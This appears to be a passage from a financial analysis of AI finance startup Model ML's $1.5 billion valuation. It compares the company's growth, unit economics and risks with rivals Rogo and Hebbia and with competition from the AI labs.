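General Atlantic announced "a $1.5 billion valuation", which could include or exclude the $250 million raised. If it includes the money, it is a post-money valuation, and the investors bought 250 / 1,500 = 16.7% of the company. If it is a pre-money valuation, the company was worth $1.75 billion after the round, and the investors bought 250 / 1,750 = 14.3%. Startups usually quote the post-money figure because it is higher, so 16.7% is more likely. In that case, the investors valued the company at $1.25 billion before adding their $250 million in cash.

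The $1.5 billion price probably overstates what the founders' shares are worth. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If the Series B investors have preferred shares with this right and somebody later buys Model ML for $400 million, they could take $250 million, or 62.5%, instead of the sixth that matches their stake. Investors with that protection can accept a higher price.

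### Growth from an unknown base

Model ML's annual recurring revenue (ARR), its subscription revenue expressed as a yearly rate, was 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Daily users rose 26-fold. Business Quarter reported on 4 December that the company had not disclosed the revenue or user numbers behind these growth rates. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Raises $75 Million to Take Junior Bankers’ Grunt Work* (2025) reported that Model ML declined to give a valuation for its seed round or its Series A, so there is no earlier price to compare with the $1.5 billion.

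Model ML's closest rival, Rogo, had an estimated ARR of $53 million in August 2026, according to *Rogo*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Axios' *Rogo taps former Grammarly CTO for next growth phase* (2026) reports that Rogo had more than 40,000 users in July, which works out to about $1,300 of ARR per user. The table shows what different levels of ARR would mean for Model ML. Its last column assumes that Model ML earns as much per user as Rogo.

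| ARR now | Price as a multiple of ARR | ARR a year earlier | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 100 | $1.25 million | 11,000 |
| $30 million | 50 | $2.5 million | 23,000 |
| $75 million | 20 | $6.25 million | 57,000 |

The bottom row seems unlikely because it would make Model ML considerably larger than Rogo, which sold shares at a $2 billion valuation in April. General Atlantic would then have invested in the larger, faster-growing company at a lower valuation.

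Sacra puts Rogo's ARR at $15 million at the end of 2025. If it grew at a steady rate to $53 million in August, it was about $28 million in April, when investors valued Rogo at $2 billion, or roughly 71 times ARR. That rate is 60% a quarter, which fits with Rogo telling Axios that ARR had grown more than 50% in the latest quarter. By August, the same valuation was only 38 times ARR. If Model ML's investors paid a multiple somewhere in that range, its ARR is between $21 million and $40 million. This is only a guess, and it can't show whether the price was fair, because it assumes that Model ML and Rogo deserve similar multiples.

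A twelvefold rise is also less remarkable from a small base. If ARR was $2.5 million in the autumn of 2025, a few large contracts could account for much of the increase.

Users grew more than twice as fast as revenue, so revenue per daily user fell by about 54% (12 / 26 = 0.46). Clients may have paid for many seats in 2025 that few people used, and staff have since taken up the software. A less favorable explanation is that Model ML won its largest clients with big discounts and cheap trials. Investors with access to the contracts could tell which is right, but the public figures are consistent with both.

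Companies have some discretion in how they calculate ARR. A company might count a one-year pilot in the same way as a five-year contract, or include a signed contract before anyone has started to use the software. The share of clients that renew would be a better guide to whether the revenue will last, but many of Model ML's clients are probably too new to have had to decide whether to renew.

### How large Model ML would have to become

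If the investors want to triple their money in five years, a return of about 25% a year, Model ML would have to be worth $4.5 billion by then, ignoring any new shares it issues. Growth will have slowed by that point, so this estimate assumes buyers will pay 10 times ARR. That is fairly generous for a mature software company, although in July investors paid 17.5 times ARR for Fireworks (2026), a company with $1 billion of ARR that helps businesses train and run their own AI models.

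At a valuation of 10 times ARR, Model ML would need ARR of $450 million. To get there in five years, it would have to grow 72% a year from $30 million, or almost double every year from $15 million.

Sacra estimates that Rogo charges about $3,300 per seat a year. At that price, Model ML would have to sell about 136,000 seats to bring in $450 million a year. Sacra counts only about 100,000 professionals at private equity firms and hedge funds worldwide, so Model ML couldn't reach the target by selling to them alone. PwC, Deloitte and EY therefore matter more to the valuation than any investment bank on the client list, because they employ far more people.

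The total market looks big enough. *Rogo* (Hanson, 2026), a Contrary Research profile, cites a forecast that financial firms will spend $7.2 billion on generative AI in 2030, up from $1.9 billion in 2025. Model ML would need about 6% of that. But the forecast covers everything from customer service to fraud detection, and much of the money will go to AI labs and cloud companies.

Charging by the seat could also reduce revenue if the product works. In the earlier example, agents saved a sixth of analysts' time, so 83 analysts could do the work of 100. A bank that cut its team accordingly would cancel 17% of its seats. Gabriel Stengel, Rogo's chief executive, wants to charge for results instead, such as a finished information memorandum for a company for sale, according to 华尔街见闻's *华尔街最火的“金融AI”创始人*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview with him. That would protect revenue when headcount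 falls, but the software vendor would bear the cost of work that isn't good enough.

### What each client costs to serve

Traditional software costs almost nothing to provide to one more user, so investors pay high multiples of its revenue. Each task an AI agent does adds cost because it uses tokens.

华尔街见闻's *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* reports that Rogo has about 600 seats at the American investment bank Baird and runs 10,000 automated tasks a week there, or roughly 870 tasks per seat each year. At $3,300 per seat, Rogo earns about $3.80 per task. If each task cost as much as the $4.70 workbook in the earlier estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the tokens alone would cost more than the subscription. Most tasks are surely much smaller than a workbook, but this shows how a heavy user could become unprofitable.

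Model ML's cheap fine-tuned models matter to its investors as well as its clients because they reduce the cost of running its agents. But the personal agent increases that cost by working around the clock. Under a fixed subscription, Model ML would pay for every analysis that nobody reads. If it charged for usage instead, the client would pay and would have a reason to turn the agent off at night.

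The engineers who build custom agents with clients are another large cost. The table below uses invented figures of $250,000 a year per engineer and $1,000 per user for AI usage.

| | Client with 50 users | Client with 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions at $3,300 | $165,000 | $3,300,000 |
| AI usage | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Engineers | $125,000 (half of one) | $500,000 (two) |
| Left over | −$10,000 | $1,800,000 |

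The small client loses money, and the large one leaves 55% of its revenue to pay for research, sales and offices. The small client may still be worth having if the engineer's work is mostly finished after the first year, or if the next client can use the same agent. If every client needs its own engineers indefinitely, Model ML is partly a consulting firm, and investors usually pay much lower multiples for consulting firms. 华尔街见闻 makes the same comparison in its account of Rogo, which built more than 2,450 custom agents with clients in one week in July.

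Data licences are probably a smaller problem for Model ML because clients often have to hold their own, as they do for its PitchBook connection. Rogo has a similar arrangement with LSEG, whose data Rogo users can access if they already have a licence for LSEG's Workspace product. But Sacra says Rogo also pays some data suppliers itself, which takes up part of its subscription revenue. Including data in the price makes a startup easier to buy from but leaves it with less of what it charges.

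Prices could rise. Sacra reports that Hebbia, the document-analysis company, charges $10,000 a year for its full product and $3,000 to $3,500 for a lighter version. A seat from the data company FactSet can cost more than $30,000. If an agent saves an analyst who costs $100 an hour 50 minutes on each deck, as in the earlier example, the savings would cover a $3,300 subscription after 40 decks. So even a mediocre agent could be worth its price to a busy bank, and a good one could be worth several times as much.

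### Rogo, Hebbia and the data companies

Rogo's valuation rose from $350 million in April 2025 to $750 million in January 2026 and $2 billion three months later. The company has raised $314 million in total, according to Hanson, a little less than Model ML has.

| Company | Latest known valuation | Estimated ARR, August 2026 | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ML | $1.5 billion (November 2026) | Undisclosed | FT Partners, HSBC, PwC, Deloitte, Moelis |
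| Rogo | $2 billion (April 2026) | $53 million | Lazard, Jefferies, Nomura, Rothschild, Moelis |
| Hebbia | $700 million (July 2024) | $48 million | Asset managers, law firms, the US Air Force |

Hebbia's valuation is only 15 times its current ARR because the price was set more than two years ago. Investors then paid 54 times ARR for a small, fast-growing company in this market, much as Model ML's investors may have done. Hebbia's ARR has since grown from $13 million to $48 million. If investors still paid 54 times ARR, it would be worth $2.6 billion. At 20 times, it would be worth $960 million, only 37% more than in 2024 despite having nearly four times the revenue. Model ML's investors face the same risk that a lower multiple will offset most of the company's revenue growth.

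Hebbia may have a newer valuation. Built In's *Hebbia Company Growth, Stability & Outlook* mentions a follow-on round in February 2026 without giving its terms. Forge's *Hebbia IPO* lists a valuation of $674 million and total funding of $250 million, compared with Sacra's $161 million. The extra funding might be the follow-on round, which would suggest that Hebbia's valuation has hardly changed. But Forge still lists the Series B as the last round, so the $674 million may date from then.

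Moelis, an American investment bank, is a client of both Rogo and Model ML. Banks can afford to try two products at a few thousand dollars a seat, and may later drop one. Some of the revenue that the two companies now report could therefore come from banks that are paying for both only during a trial period.

Model ML also competes with companies that supply its data. FactSet sells a tool that builds pitch decks inside Microsoft Office, and S&P has added an AI assistant to Capital IQ. Sacra points out that these companies already have contracts with most banks and could include AI features at little extra charge. But each has a reason to favour its own data, while a bank usually wants to combine several sources.

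### Whether the labs will take the market

The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* describes "nagging doubts" about whether Anthropic and OpenAI will wipe out startups like these. Both labs already sell to financial firms. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025 and later added an Excel add-in, connections to Capital IQ and Morningstar, and ready-made instructions for valuations and due diligence. By October 2025, OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers to help train its models on their work, according to Hanson.

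The labs now make much the same pitch as Model ML. Anthropic's head of banking told a New York conference in June that the future was agents working autonomously alongside employees (Ni, 2026, *'Stop prompting, start delegating'*).

A lab can charge less than a startup that buys its models, because the lab pays only to run them while the startup pays list price or close to it. The lab also knows what its next model will do and can build products for it before anyone else. Hanson adds that Rogo's costs, abilities and plans depend partly on companies that compete with it. Model ML also depends on competitors, although its own open-weight models reduce that dependence.

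The harness experiments described earlier support this side of the argument, because harnesses generally helped strong AI models less than weak ones.

Stengel replies that finance needs a lot of software that the labs won't want to build, such as controls that track who has seen market-moving information, and secure data rooms where two companies exchange documents before a merger. He thinks a company could earn $5 billion a year from such software, an amount he compares to a penny on the pavement for Anthropic. A lab that hopes to be worth trillions may well leave the data rooms to others, but Anthropic has already built the Excel add-in and the valuation templates, which are much closer to what Model ML sells.

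Stengel also told Axios that businesses need more than access to a model, citing the labs' purchases of consulting firms and their hiring of engineers to work at clients' offices. This is a good argument that businesses will want the service, but a poor one that they will buy it from startups, because the labs are acquiring the ability to provide it themselves.

Model ML relies more on neutrality. A bank that buys its agents from Anthropic will probably get Anthropic's models even when OpenAI's are better or cheaper, while a neutral supplier can switch. However, Rogo and Hebbia also use models from several suppliers, so neutrality is a reason to choose a startup over a lab but not to choose Model ML over Rogo.

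Banks could also build their own agents and decide how neutral to make them. Sacra lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citi as doing this, and Citi has used Claude for it. Banks that build agents can still buy them from others. JPMorgan's growth fund has invested in Rogo, and Citi joined Barclays, BNP Paribas, MUFG and Société Générale in putting about $30 million into it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by 华尔街见闻. Smaller banks have less choice because they can't afford a large AI team.

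Model ML's *Build Digital Teammates for Finance*, a guide the company writes for AI search tools, describes a market in which banks give everyone a general assistant and also give deal teams a specialised product. This seems a fair description of 2026, but the price assumes that banks will still want to pay for both in 2031.

More than a year after Anthropic launched its finance product, the startups are still growing. Sacra estimates that Hebbia's ARR grew 60% in eight months and that Rogo's more than tripled. But Rogo sells multi-year contracts, so a bank that decided tomorrow to use Claude instead might keep paying Rogo for another two years. The first big round of renewals will be a much better test of whether the startups can keep their customers.

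### Clients and suppliers that own shares

Several of Model ML's backers, including FT Partners and HSBC, also do business with it. Such ties are common in the market; Rogo, for example, also has banks among its investors.

The stakes held by FT Partners and HSBC are some evidence of demand. FT Partners' bankers use the software every day, so the firm probably knows its faults better than an outside investor could. HSBC's stake is weaker evidence because the people who chose the investment may never have made a pitch deck with the software. The stake came from a venture programme inside an alternatives business that manages $81 billion, according to Stanciuc.

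A shareholder also has a reason to buy the software regardless of its quality. Suppose investors value Model ML at 50 times ARR, and a client with a 2% stake signs a contract for $1 million a year. The contract adds $50 million to the valuation, and the client's stake gains $1 million on paper, as much as the first year's subscription. Nothing suggests that FT Partners or HSBC bought the software for this reason. But revenue from shareholders deserves a lower multiple than revenue from clients who gain only if the product works, and Model ML could help by publishing how much comes from each group. PwC and Deloitte aren't among its named investors, so their spending would be better evidence that the product works.

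Microsoft supplies Model ML's cloud service and owns shares in the company through its venture fund, M12. It also sells Copilot, an AI assistant built into the same Office programs in which Model ML's agents work, and helps Model ML's competitors. Rogo became a launch partner for Copilot in Excel in June 2026, according to Hanson, and Hebbia runs OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure.

Microsoft therefore earns money from this market whichever startup wins, and some of M12's investment will probably return to Microsoft as payments for Azure. The investment suggests that Microsoft would rather have specialist agents inside Office than outside it. It doesn't confirm the $1.5 billion price, because M12 invested later and on undisclosed terms. Microsoft could also still add the most popular features to Copilot.

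OpenAI sells AI models to Model ML, promotes it in customer stories and competes with it. The stories are good evidence that Model ML uses a lot of tokens, since OpenAI has little reason to feature a small customer. They are weaker evidence that banks value the results, because OpenAI charges for tokens whether or not the resulting deck is good.

### A private round in a falling market

Model ML announced its round in a bad month for AI shares. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors worried about how companies would finance AI spending and whether it would pay off. On 17 November, when Model ML announced the round, Taiwan's main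 share index fell 2.3% as investors sold American AI shares, according to a market report published alongside 何's article.

Private investors kept buying stakes in startups. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) lists notable rounds totalling $4 billion in the week to 14 November. EconoTimes reported that Mercor, which runs one of the banking benchmarks described earlier, had doubled its valuation to $20 billion.

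This doesn't necessarily mean that private investors disagreed with the stock market. They usually negotiate a price weeks or months before the announcement, so General Atlantic may have agreed to $1.5 billion while shares were near their peak. Nobody has to mark down a private company on the day stocks fall, either. If investors paid a quarter less for each dollar of Model ML's revenue, the company would be worth $1.125 billion, and it would need a third more revenue to get back to $1.5 billion. At its recent growth rate of twelvefold a year, or about 23% a month, that would take less than two months. At 72% a year, it would take about six months.

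The share slump could raise or lower Model ML's costs. The labs may cut prices if they have built more computing capacity than they need, or raise them if they run short of money. A bigger worry is that the slump could leave Model ML's clients with fewer deals. Hanson notes that companies worth $4.8 trillion changed hands in 2025, up 36% in a year, and that the AI boom drove much of the increase. Banks with fewer deals would have less money for software and fewer analysts to use it. But with $250 million of new cash, Model ML is well placed to survive a bad year or two.

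General Atlantic's stated reasons for investing are about adoption. Paul Stamas, its global head of financial services, said that banks and advisory firms were moving quickly from experiments to everyday use, that Model ML had built its product for them, and that customers were trusting it with increasingly complex work. Bacudo reported that Nigel Morris of QED said the product was already "deeply embedded inside some of the world's largest institutions".

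Neither investor mentioned profits, renewals or competition from the labs, but investors rarely do in press releases, and General Atlantic presumably saw the accounts before it paid. Its reasons would justify a high price if the agents become as hard to remove from a bank as Excel. But nearly all the reasons Stamas gave also apply to Rogo, and many banks have yet to decide whether they need either company once the labs' own products improve.
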